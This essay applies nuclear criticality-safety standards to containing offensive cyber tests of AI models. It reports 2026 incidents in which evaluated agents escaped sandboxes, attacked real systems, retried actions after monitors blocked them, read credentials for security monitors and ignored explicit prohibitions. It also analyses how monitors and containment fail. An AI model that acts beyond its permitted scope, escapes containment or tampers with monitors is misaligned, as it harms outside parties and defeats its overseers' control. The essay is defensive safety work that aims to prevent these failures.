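Ending the run matters because a model can otherwise try again. Suppose a monitor blocks 95 per cent of forbidden actions and its errors are independent. If the monitor ends the run at the first block, the model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a forbidden action. If the model can continue and makes 20 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

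Anthropic saw this behaviour when it applied Claude Code's auto mode to the records of its incidents. Auto mode blocks dangerous actions but lets the agent continue, and it would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic resumed the run from those blocks, the model often tried something similar and was blocked again. It attempted only fairly simple changes, and Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped it. Auto mode would have blocked only 7 per cent of the internal research model's actions, possibly because its instructions allowed normal capture-the-flag activity.

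False alarms also make a blocking monitor unusable. Anthropic's public cyber classifiers flagged more than 40 per cent of the steps in each of the three incidents it studied, including many before the model had reached the internet. They were reacting to the offensive task itself. A monitor for these tests has to allow an attack on the fictional target and block the same attack on anyone else, so it depends on the list of permitted targets.

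Blocking monitors can also fail silently. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets during the July intrusion, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. This does not mean the agents disabled the tool, which raised the alarm on 19 July, but a monitor is a poor second control if the system it watches can get the means to tamper with it. OpenAI now plans regular automatic probes to check that its controls work. Testers could do the same at the start of each run by sending a harmless but forbidden request from inside the sandbox and cancelling the run if the monitor fails to block it.

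## When containment permits a single contingency

A chain reaction behind a thick enough wall may hurt nobody, so the nuclear standards require one contingency instead of two in that situation. The American Nuclear Society's *Criteria for Nuclear Criticality Safety Controls in Operations with Shielding and Confinement* (2015), also called ANSI/ANS-8.10, covers plants whose shielding would stop the radiation from an accident and whose confinement would keep radioactive material from spreading. Some plants already have such walls because they process highly radioactive material. Distance can replace some or all of the shielding.

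ANS reaffirmed the standard in 2025. In May 2026, ANS confirmed in reply to an inquiry that a plant meeting the standard's criteria may run an operation in which a single unlikely change could cause a criticality accident. The main criteria limit the dose people would receive from such an accident. A person outside the shielded area should receive no more than 10 rem in total during and after the accident. A person outside the restricted area, the zone to which the plant controls access, should receive no more than 0.5 rem. By comparison, NRC treats an accident as high-consequence if a worker could receive more than 100 rem.

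ANS advises plants to keep such operations to a minimum. If a plant relies mainly on procedures to prevent an accident, it should write them so that no single inadvertent departure, such as forgetting to add a neutron absorber, can cause one. This means a plant could rely on one sturdy pipe, but probably not on one worker remembering a step.

The exemption also ends when anyone enters the shielded area, for example for maintenance. While people are inside, ANSI/ANS-8.1 applies, including its recommendation of double contingency. Managers therefore have to decide which standard applies to each operation in the room. In practice, before anyone goes in, the plant needs to restore double contingency or remove enough material to make an accident impossible.

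### Whether a harmless accident is acceptable

ANS reasons that its standards exist to protect workers and the public, and that past accidents in shielded plants mainly caused disruption and expense. McLaughlin and colleagues found that none of those accidents gave anyone a dose above current occupational limits. ANS adds that nobody can eliminate all risk, so a plant should spend about as much on preventing criticality accidents as on other hazards with similar consequences.

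The exemption seems to contradict ANSI/ANS-8.1, which requires a process to stay subcritical in every credible abnormal condition. ANS replies that managers may use a less strict definition of "credible" when shielding protects people. That formally removes the contradiction, but whether a condition counts as credible then depends on who would be hurt as well as how likely the condition is.

The NRC's requirement that prevention come first, in 10 CFR 70.61(d), reflects the opposite view. While the NRC was writing it, industry representatives asked the agency not to class criticality accidents as high-consequence events, which a plant may address either by making them highly unlikely or by limiting their effects. The NRC removed criticality accidents from that category, but covered them with a separate rule that does not allow a plant to rely on limiting the effects. In 2005, NRC staff concluded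 that the separate rule was the stricter of the two.

The NRC wanted to stop plants from treating a chain reaction as acceptable whenever the dose stayed below a threshold. Its staff pointed out that preventing chain reactions also prevents the deaths and injuries they would cause, while a plant could avoid those harms and still have a chain reaction. They allowed for extraordinarily rare cases in which prevention alone is not enough, but the plant must show convincingly that it has no practicable alternative. The NRC's three grounds for dismissing an event as not credible do not include shielding, so a plant it licenses would struggle to use ANS's more flexible definition.

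ANS has the better argument where engineers know the worst possible dose and can rely on the shielding. The NRC's rule is safer where the dose estimate could be wrong, because the dose depends on where people are standing and whether the shielding is intact. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the worst that an offensive cyber test could do outside containment, which favours the NRC's approach.

### Chain reactions on purpose

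ANSI/ANS-8.10 does not cover critical experiments, which are the closer parallel to capability tests because they approach a chain reaction on purpose. The American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (ANSI/ANS-1, 2000) explains that experimenters often cannot work out the exact settings of their controls or shutdown devices beforehand, because finding them is the purpose of the experiment. The standard accepts a higher chance of an accident than would be tolerable in a reactor. The assemblies hold little energy and few fission products, so a well-designed facility can protect people with simple operating rules.

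Los Alamos adopted those rules after two deaths. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks by hand around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core as a reflector. McLaughlin and colleagues report that he could tell from the neutron counters that one more brick would take the core past critical. He began to pull the brick away but dropped it on top of the pile. He received about 510 rem and died 28 days later.

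*Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* (Paxton, 1978) reports that the laboratory continued to assemble urgently needed experiments by hand. Nine months after the first accident, Louis Slotin was demonstrating the technique with the same core, lowering a beryllium shell over it with one edge resting on the tip of a screwdriver. The shell slipped, and he died nine days later. In both experiments, one slip of the hand was enough to cause the accident, and no shielding protected the people in the room.

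Malenfant, a former staff member, recounts in the letter *Lest We Forget* that the laboratory's deputy director then prohibited these experiments until they could be done remotely. The first remote experiment was run on 13 April 1947 from a control room a quarter of a mile away. *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site* (Paxton, 1983) explains that the laboratory considered heavy walls and complex robots but chose distance and simple machines. It relied on gravity, the most reliable fail-safe mechanism available, to pull an assembly apart in an emergency.

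In his foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, Paxton recalled that the person at the controls exclaimed "a disaster!" during the first accidental burst under remote operation. Nobody was hurt, but Paxton still thought the operators should have avoided the errors that caused such bursts. His view is close to the NRC's.

The review shows how much more a person's position mattered than the size of the burst:

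| Accident | Fissions (× 10^15) | Where people were | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945 | 10 | Stacking bricks by hand | One death |
| Los Alamos, 1946 | 3 | Around the assembly | One death; seven others received 37 to 360 rem |
| Los Alamos, 1957 | 120 | A quarter of a mile away | No significant dose |
| Sarov, Russia, March 1963 | 5 | Adjusting the machine | Two people received about 370 and 550 rem and survived |
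| Livermore, California, March 1963 | 376 | Outside a heavily shielded vault | No dose above 0.12 rem |
| Chelyabinsk-70, Russia, 1968 | 60 | Guiding a part into place | Two deaths |
| Sarov, 1997 | 10,000, over 6.5 days | Building the assembly by hand | One death |

The Livermore burst released about 125 times as much energy as the one that killed Slotin. The review describes fifteen accidents with metal assemblies of this general kind. Five people died in the five accidents that happened while people were working at the assembly. In the other ten, nobody received a significant dose.

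### How far away is far enough

Engineers can estimate how much protection distance gives. Ignoring the air, radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance:

dose ∝ number of fissions ÷ distance²

At Chelyabinsk-70, a burst of 6 × 10^16 fissions gave a man 1.7 metres away between 500 and 1,000 rem. A quarter of a mile, about 402 metres, is 236 times as far, so the dose there would be about 56,000 times smaller, between 0.01 and 0.02 rem.

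In *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility*, Geer, Koontz and colleagues considered an extreme accident of 10^19 fissions and concluded that distance, with extra shielding in some cases, would protect the staff. The formula gives between 1.5 and 3 rem for this accident. This estimate is crude because air absorbs some radiation and scatters some towards the ground, but even three times that dose would be below the 10 rem that ANSI/ANS-8.10 allows.

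The margin matters because experts can misjudge the size of a burst. In 1954, experimenters in Idaho deliberately pushed a small reactor called BORAX-I far enough to melt part of its fuel. They expected the burst to release 80 megajoules, but it released 135 and destroyed the reactor, McLaughlin and colleagues report. The site was remote, so nobody was exposed to radiation.

### Shutdown devices and a locked gate

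ANSI/ANS-1 also requires every assembly to have at least two safety devices that stop the reaction automatically at a preset radiation level and that staff can also trigger by hand. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (2026) confirms that each device must be able to shut down the assembly alone. Each must leave the assembly subcritical by at least one dollar, a unit equal to the gap between a reaction that barely sustains itself and one that can grow in a fraction of a second.

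The safety devices must act faster than any anticipated operation can push the assembly towards criticality, and must work independently of the control system. At least two radiation detectors must each be able to trigger a shutdown, and a loss of power to any safety device must also cause one. Because criticality is often the aim, the standard cannot require two unlikely changes before it occurs, and instead requires two independent ways to end the reaction.

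These devices cannot replace the separation. In the 1997 accident at Sarov, the control room was behind about three metres of concrete, but the experimenter was on the other side, building the assembly by hand. He had copied the outer diameter of a copper reflector from an old logbook as 265 millimetres instead of 205. As he positioned another piece of copper, it dropped onto the assembly and started a chain reaction. The automatic safety system lowered the table as designed, but this had no effect on the reaction. He left at once but had already received a fatal dose.

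The earlier accident at Sarov happened during maintenance. Parts from an experiment two days earlier were still in the machine when two men began adjusting its lift mechanism. They accidentally closed the assembly, and the automatic shutdown did not work because its detectors were not operating. The control panel was behind concrete, but that could not protect people standing beside the machine.

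Los Alamos used a key to make this kind of mistake harder. *Operating Procedures for the Pajarito Site Critical Assembly Facility* (Malenfant, 1983) describes a system in which the same key opened the gate to an assembly building and set the building's switch in the control room. To run an assembly remotely, staff had to leave the key in the switch, so nobody could use it to open the gate. When they turned the switch to allow entry, the control room could no longer power the machines. The gate was also part of the shutdown circuit, so the assembly could run only while the gate was closed.

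As a narrow exception, the procedures allowed an experienced person to be inside in remote mode to observe or adjust a moving part, but only if the assembly was physically unable to multiply the neutrons from a source more than tenfold, which corresponds to a k-eff of about 0.9. Staff could ensure this by removing some of the nuclear material or inserting a mechanical stop.

### An offline test network as a shield

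Under ANSI/ANS-8.10, harm to people requires both an unlikely change and a failure of the shield, so two obstacles to harm remain. If an offensive cyber test uses its sandbox as the shield that reduces the required contingencies to one, the remaining contingency must be something other than a sandbox failure.

A software sandbox is also a poor analogue of concrete shielding. Concrete stops radiation by its mass, and a burst barely weakens it. Engineers can calculate how much thicker the wall must be for a larger burst. A sandbox may contain the kind of flaw that the model is there to find, and that flaw remains usable until somebody repairs it. A more capable model is more likely to escape and could do more harm outside.

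Real shielding also has doors and other weak points. Its advantage is that radiation does not search for them. A sandbox can have the same advantage if its protection comes from a missing connection. People use the word "offline" for several arrangements, and they differ in this respect:

| Arrangement | What keeps the model inside | Could the model defeat it through software? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox program on a connected computer | The program's restrictions | Yes, if the program has a flaw |
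| Separate network with a firewall or an approved outside service | Rules in the equipment or service | Yes, if the model can gain control of either |
| Machines with no cable or radio link to anything outside | The absence of a route | Not without a person or device to carry something across |

Only the last arrangement is comparable to concrete or distance as containment. OpenAI's July test used the second, because its package service had internet access. Anthropic's tests show that staff may believe they have the last arrangement when a connection is still open.

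Complete isolation also takes a lot of work. Large models usually run in data centres, so the machines under attack have to exchange messages with a computer elsewhere. That link breaks the isolation unless the boundary also encloses the computers that run the model. The testers would also have to load every tool beforehand and find a safe way to take the results out. For many tests, keeping two contingencies may be easier than building a boundary strong enough to justify relying on one.

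### Earning the exemption

The developer would first need equivalents of the two dose limits. The area just outside the shield might be the developer's own network, where staff can detect and repair damage. The area beyond the restricted zone would be everyone else's systems. The developer might tolerate a harmless signal reaching one of its own monitored machines, but the limit for other people's systems should be zero, because the developer has no right to accept even a small intrusion on their behalf.

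The analysis would then have to assume the worst case inside the boundary, as the Los Alamos analysis did when it assumed 10^19 fissions. Testers would assume that the model controls every machine, account and service in the sandbox, and show that it still has no way out. They could not rely on the model holding back or on flaws being hard to find. If containment depends on software that the model can reach, the sandbox does not qualify, no matter how many earlier models it has contained.

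People can defeat physical isolation too, so the rule about a single departure from procedure should also apply here. One person should not be able to open the boundary by plugging in the wrong cable or approving the wrong configuration. A lock on the network port, with the key held by someone outside the test team, would help, as would a check for open connections before each run. Approvals could also be set to expire, as in Malenfant's procedures, under which an experimental plan at Los Alamos lapsed after two years unless the laboratory renewed it.

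All of the tests behind the 2026 incidents needed two contingencies, because each left the model a route out of containment.

### What ends it

In a test network, a connection that lets the model reach a real system is equivalent to a person entering the shielded area. It could be a maintenance link, a staff member's remote login, a software update or a tool that contacts an outside service. Even if the connection lasts only a few minutes and has nothing to do with the test, the exemption does not apply while it is open, and the test needs two contingencies.

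Testers could adapt the design of the Los Alamos key by using a physical switch that supplies power either to the maintenance port or to the machines that run the model, but never to both. If anyone opened the port during a run, the run would stop. The switch should be outside the sandbox, where no instruction from the model can change it. A written rule to disconnect the maintenance line before testing would be a much weaker safeguard.

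Before maintenance on a test network, staff should erase the machines and rebuild them from a clean copy that the model could not have altered. A critical assembly becomes subcritical once its parts are far enough apart, but a test network can keep files, stolen credentials and altered settings after the model stops. Connecting the network to the internet in that state resembles working on the Sarov machine with the assembly still inside. If staff need any of the contents for study, they should first move them to another isolated system.

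Sometimes staff have to test a connection while the rest of the system is running. The Los Alamos exception offers a way to do this. Removing nuclear material kept the assembly well below criticality while a person was inside. Staff could similarly replace the model with a simple program that sends a few fixed, harmless messages. They could then check the equipment with the line open, and close the line before loading the model again.

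## Two independent controls for an offensive test

A test that cannot run on completely isolated machines needs two contingencies on every path to a real system. Since July 2026 the organisations involved in the incidents have published the controls they now use or are building. Some of these would make a good pair, but others only look like two layers, because one mistake could still cause an out-of-scope action.

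### What testers have changed

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber testing of its unreleased models, and has since resumed it under written practices. It has asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices, and it follows them in its own tests.

By default, an evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the interface that carries messages to and from the model, and the keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox. Testers verify this configuration before every evaluation. If a task needs the internet, Anthropic and the testers first determine whether they could reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its scope.

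Before a series of runs, testers also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. People supervise it closely, the sandbox has no internet connection, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it escapes. Anthropic recommends doing this inside a second sandbox, which should keep an escape from becoming an accident. Testers must confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that finds its target is offline may look for another way to finish.

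The prompt has to state the permitted targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic wants the prompt to use instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake. During the run, a monitor that has been given the permitted scope tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

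OpenAI has concentrated on the network because its agents escaped through a shared package service. High-risk model code must now run in virtual machines, which separate it from the physical computer. It must also run behind two separate layers of network isolation, one for the sandbox and one for the surrounding cluster of computers. OpenAI has removed the package service from these environments and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that a run can reach. Further controls should stop a run, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

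OpenAI is also developing tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and others that end a run if the person paged does not respond quickly. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, the company has built offline environments for training and testing and has used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as four layers of defence.

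Before its incident, AISI had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, where open internet access was standard. Staff must now justify that access. AISI also promised monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and extra checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most evaluations.

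AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes software that predates the incident and runs a model's actions in an isolated environment. The isolation held in July, so the more urgent problem was the traffic that AISI deliberately allowed through.

### Which pairs would pass

The table below pairs the published controls and applies the NRC's criteria for nuclear plants to them. The last two columns are judgements about how each pair would perform on the path from the model to a real system.

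| Pair | Different parameters? | Possible shared cause | Engineered? | Failure noticed quickly? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and cluster firewall | No, both limit network reach | A service that both let through; one administrator account over both | Both | Yes, if staff test each layer separately | Passes on NRC's terms only where no shared service leads outside |
| Closed network and monitor that blocks actions in advance | Yes | A false description of the test that misleads staff and monitor | Both, though the monitor may rely on a model's judgement | Yes for the network, with a check before each run; for the monitor, only if staff test it | Passes in design; evidence on missed actions is thin |
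| Closed network and monitor that ends the run after a violation | Yes | The same | Both | The same | Fails if the first violation can do harm |
| Closed network and written instruction | Yes | A task that pushes the model to get past both | Network only | No for the instruction | Fails |
| Safeguards off only where the network is closed | No, only the network control remains | One open connection removes all the protection | Depends on how the tester enforces it | Yes, with a check before each run | Fails on its own |
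| Restricted internet access and blocking monitor | Yes | A permitted site where an agent can also do harm | Both | Depends on testing | Too little evidence |

#### Two layers of network control

OpenAI's two network layers are a clear improvement on the July arrangement. OpenAI designed the new architecture on the assumption that an agent could take over any single run, service or computer, which is the right assumption for a test of offensive skill. Both layers limit the same parameter, so the pair would not meet DOE's 2007 guidelines, but NRC would accept the pair if an accident still required two independent failures.

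Whether it does depends on what the layers let through. High-risk runs have no direct route to the internet, but some can use a service that supplies cached internet material for specific workflows. Both layers have to allow this traffic, just as both barriers in July had to allow traffic to the package service. According to OpenAI's report, agents used an earlier web cache in May to reach and write to outside sites. If taking control of the new service would be enough to get out, a run that uses it has only one contingency on that path, however strong the two layers are elsewhere.

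OpenAI has strengthened its supporting services and monitors approved connections for intrusions and for data leaving the network. Its stated goal is for even the loss of a whole cluster to leave "minimal, if any, paths outward". Double contingency requires analysts to examine each path that may remain. The attacks by OpenAI's own models are useful evidence, but they would most directly support a claim that the controls are independent if some runs began with the model already in control of the sandbox or the cached service.

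Anthropic had a related gap. Before July, it had largely finished hardening its own computers, including blocking all outgoing traffic from its clusters by default, but this did not protect a test at an outside firm. A cluster firewall can be one of the two contingencies only for runs behind it.

#### A closed network and a monitor

A closed network and a blocking monitor make the strongest of these pairs. The network limits which systems the model can reach and the monitor limits what it does, so the pair fits the NRC's preference for controlling different parameters. It also suits a model that searches for a way out, because the monitor can react to the first signs of success. Anthropic's classifier, which also looks for unexpected internet access, can reveal the first failure before it leads to a second.

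Anthropic requires its partners' monitors only to end the exercise after a run has violated its scope, whereas its own classifier blocks the action before it happens. AISI's phrase "flag or block" covers both kinds of monitor. Ending the run would be enough if the first violation were harmless, such as loading a public web page, but not if it were an attack on a real company.

The monitor also has to identify the right target, which can be difficult. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how one fictional company came to share its name with a real website. Irregular, which built the faulty environment for Anthropic, normally checks for such overlaps, but the first review missed this little-known site. A monitor that identified the target by name would have treated an attack on the real site as permitted. The task also gave the target's internal network addresses, which a monitor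 could have used to distinguish the two.

Irregular now wants to check names again before each run, because someone may have registered a matching domain since the firm designed the test. The check is worthwhile, but it would not have prevented the other attacks that Anthropic reported in July, which did not depend on a shared name.

Suppose somebody leaves a connection open in one run in 1,000, and a blocking monitor misses one forbidden action in 20. If the model always attempts such an action when it can, one run in 20,000 ends in an accident. A programme of 141,006 runs, the number in Anthropic's first review, would have about seven accidents. If a check before each run finds 95 per cent of open connections, the accident rate falls to one in 400,000, and the chance of at least one accident in the programme is about 30 per cent.

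These numbers are invented and assume that faults arise independently. In practice, a misunderstanding between two companies can leave a connection open for months, and a check that misses it once may miss it every time. The example still shows that a good pair of controls may not be enough for a large programme, and that a quick check can help as much as a large improvement in the monitor.

The figure for missed actions is the least certain. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its three main incidents. But if each incident counts as one independent trial, three successes out of three are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a miss rate as high as 63 per cent. Real examples for testing a monitor are also scarce, because the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, according to the company, and usually after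 hundreds of steps.

Newer models may also be harder to monitor. Drawing on AISI's testing of new models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A monitor that passed with one model therefore needs to be tested again with the next. A simple rule that blocks traffic to unlisted addresses should be less affected than a monitor that has to interpret the model's reasoning.

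#### A written instruction

AISI's July test shows that a partial instruction gives little protection. According to OpenAI's (2026) account of outside tests of its models, the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. It did not specify how the agents could use the open internet, where the out-of-scope actions took place.

A complete instruction would do better, but AISI's replays found that models sometimes ignore explicit prohibitions too. Unless a monitor is running, there is no sign of this failure until the model acts. *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian government's November 2026 guidance for such tests, also cautions against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. An instruction takes little effort and is worth giving because it may reduce how often the other controls are needed,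 but it does not count as a second independent control alongside a closed network.

#### Safeguards off only on a closed network

A rule that lets testers switch off a model's safeguards only on a closed network leaves just one control in place, the closed network. This was the case in Anthropic's tests.

How often the rule fails depends partly on how the tester enforces it. OpenAI uses technical controls to keep high-risk runs off the internet. Anthropic is building controls that should stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. Both are better than a written instruction, because they do not depend on somebody remembering it. But they make the single contingency less likely without adding a second one, so the test still needs something like a blocking monitor.

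#### Restricted internet access

When a test needs the internet, Anthropic asks whether testers could reliably detect and halt an out-of-scope run. Meeting this condition provides only one control. Network isolation no longer prevents an accident, so a single out-of-scope action that testers miss is enough to cause one.

AISI's fine-grained network controls could serve as the second control, depending on what they restrict. The most serious attack in AISI's test took place on GitHub, where people publish and download software. A list of sites permitted for downloading tools might well have included it. To prevent an attack there, the network control would have to let an agent download tools but not open an account or send anything. An accident would then require both that limit and the monitor to fail.

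The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, with permissions limited to what the task needs. Short lifetimes also help meet the requirement that the two failures be concurrent, because a stolen key that expires after an hour is useful to an agent only if the second control fails within that hour.

### What a closed test can miss

Each of these controls can make a test less informative. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is at times critical, because real attackers rely on the internet and a test without it is less realistic. AISI had enabled access for a similar reason, to give agents the conditions a capable human attacker would have. An agent that cannot look up documentation or download a tool may fail at a task that the same model could complete for a criminal who gave it internet access.

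A falsely reassuring result could do more harm than the test itself. A developer that underestimates a model's capabilities may release it with safeguards that are too weak. A fuel plant has no equivalent problem, because adding a control to a tank does not lead anyone to underestimate how dangerous the uranium is.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) illustrates the value of testing. Tests of GPT-6 Astra beyond its default public configuration led OpenAI to judge that it was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release because of this possibility, and it used the time to strengthen safeguards. During one benchmark, the model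 also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers.

The same results show that the objection does not apply to every test. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, so more realistic conditions could not have raised its score. Realism matters most when a model falls just short of a threshold, because internet access might then change the conclusion. A developer could reserve internet access for those cases and use closed networks for the rest, much like the case-by-case approach AISI and Anthropic have adopted.

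Added restraints can also lower a score. Suppose a monitor has a 0.1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm at each step of a legitimate attack and ends the run when it does. It would interrupt 39 per cent of 500-step runs. Testers could exclude these runs, but if the most skilful attacks trigger the most alarms, the remaining score would still be too low. A prompt with strict limits may have a similar effect if it leads a model to abandon a permitted approach that is not clearly in scope.

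Testers can bring the necessary parts of the internet inside the test environment. OpenAI does this with offline environments and cached services, although a cached service needs the scrutiny described above. AISI wants network controls that restrict what agents can reach while preserving the realism its cyber ranges need. Neither approach can reproduce everything an attacker might find online, so some loss of realism is likely.

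Another answer is to measure skill and conduct separately. OpenAI tested whether models attack surrounding systems when a task is too hard, using the most difficult ExploitGym tasks and decoy targets. It ran the test in a simulated environment, with safeguards that observed the model without blocking it. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Safeguards that only observe don't affect the result, but they also don't prevent harm, so they are suitable only where the model can't reach any real systems.

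Anthropic went further when it tested a model it had deliberately trained to cheat. Another language model simulated the result of every action, so no attack could reach a real system. This makes the test very safe, but it can show that a model is willing to attack a server without showing whether the attack would have worked. A test of offensive skill still needs real software to attack, and therefore real containment.

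Time is also limited. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release. Anthropic asks testers to check the sandbox at length before they begin and to confirm that every task is solvable. The hardest tasks are the most useful for finding a model's limits, but they are also the hardest to confirm, since nobody may have solved them yet. OpenAI's experience with 198 unsolved tasks suggests that skipping this confirmation loses more time than it saves. Developers who want both speed and safety could approve environments well before a model is ready and leave only the short checks for the final days.

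If a test has an open connection, its two contingencies must come from other controls, which will sometimes be expensive. A developer can accept that expense if it thinks the result is worth it. The evidence from 2026 suggests that testers were running realistic tests without spending money on those controls, leaving outsiders to bear the risk.

### Who checks the controls

Most of this rests on what organisations say about their own tests. In nuclear plants, the team that wants to run a process does not judge its safety alone. ANSI/ANS-8.19, the American standard on managing criticality safety, requires an independent assessment to confirm that the safety evaluation is adequate before an operation starts. People who understand criticality safety must also review operations at least once a year, and as far as practicable they should not be directly responsible for the work. These reviewers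 can work for the same company as the people running the operation.

The summer's incidents show what can happen without such a check. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular was behind the tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems. A spokesperson called the three cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The firm declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients. Because all three developers relied on Irregular, one fault became a common-cause failure.

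OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July. Its models, like Anthropic's, had been falsely told that they had no internet access. If any of the three developers had checked that statement against the live machines, all three might have learned of the fault.

Irregular has responded by expanding its manual reviews, setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and planning a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers. The internal team resembles the independent reviewers of ANSI/ANS-8.19. OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing, covering isolation, credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a run, and requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Irregular is writing a white paper on best practice, and OpenAI plans to contribute.

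Outside evaluators have since gained much closer access to two developers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

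The scope of these arrangements will determine how much they reveal about containment, which the outside investigation of OpenAI's July incident did not assess. ANSI/ANS-8.19 requires the assessment before work begins, when a reviewer can still prevent an accident. An embedded evaluator who examines a test afterwards can find the cause, but too late to prevent harm to the affected company.

METR's role is also a possible shared cause of failure. It has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, it helped investigate OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic and AISI both asked it for reviews of their own. If METR overlooks a type of fault, several organisations may all miss it, as happened with Irregular's environment. OpenAI's use of four assessors reduces this risk, provided more than one of them examines containment.

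Assessors also need a standard to check against, and these tests do not yet have an established one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published briefs on security practices for AI agents and on reporting incidents, but as of September its *Publications* list contained no title devoted to containing offensive cyber tests. The Australian guidance fills part of the gap and recommends that organisations test their emergency shutdown procedures, but it is only advisory. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute wants to work with industry to develop practices that could later inform formal standards, and does not seek to mandate requirements.

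An American standard may come sooner. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the six companies signed in September. The standards would be most useful here if they covered tests at outside firms, since Irregular is not one of the six and its environment caused three of the companies' problems.

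Independent checks remain necessary even at organisations that have already tightened their procedures. On 1 December AISI reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had compromised the simulated network in every completed run. A set-up error had given them extra access at the start. That is a measurement fault, which is very different from an attack on a real company. But it resembles a sandbox with an unplanned internet connection, because in both cases the actual set-up differs from the plan. A reviewer who compares the set-up with the plan before the first run could find either fault.
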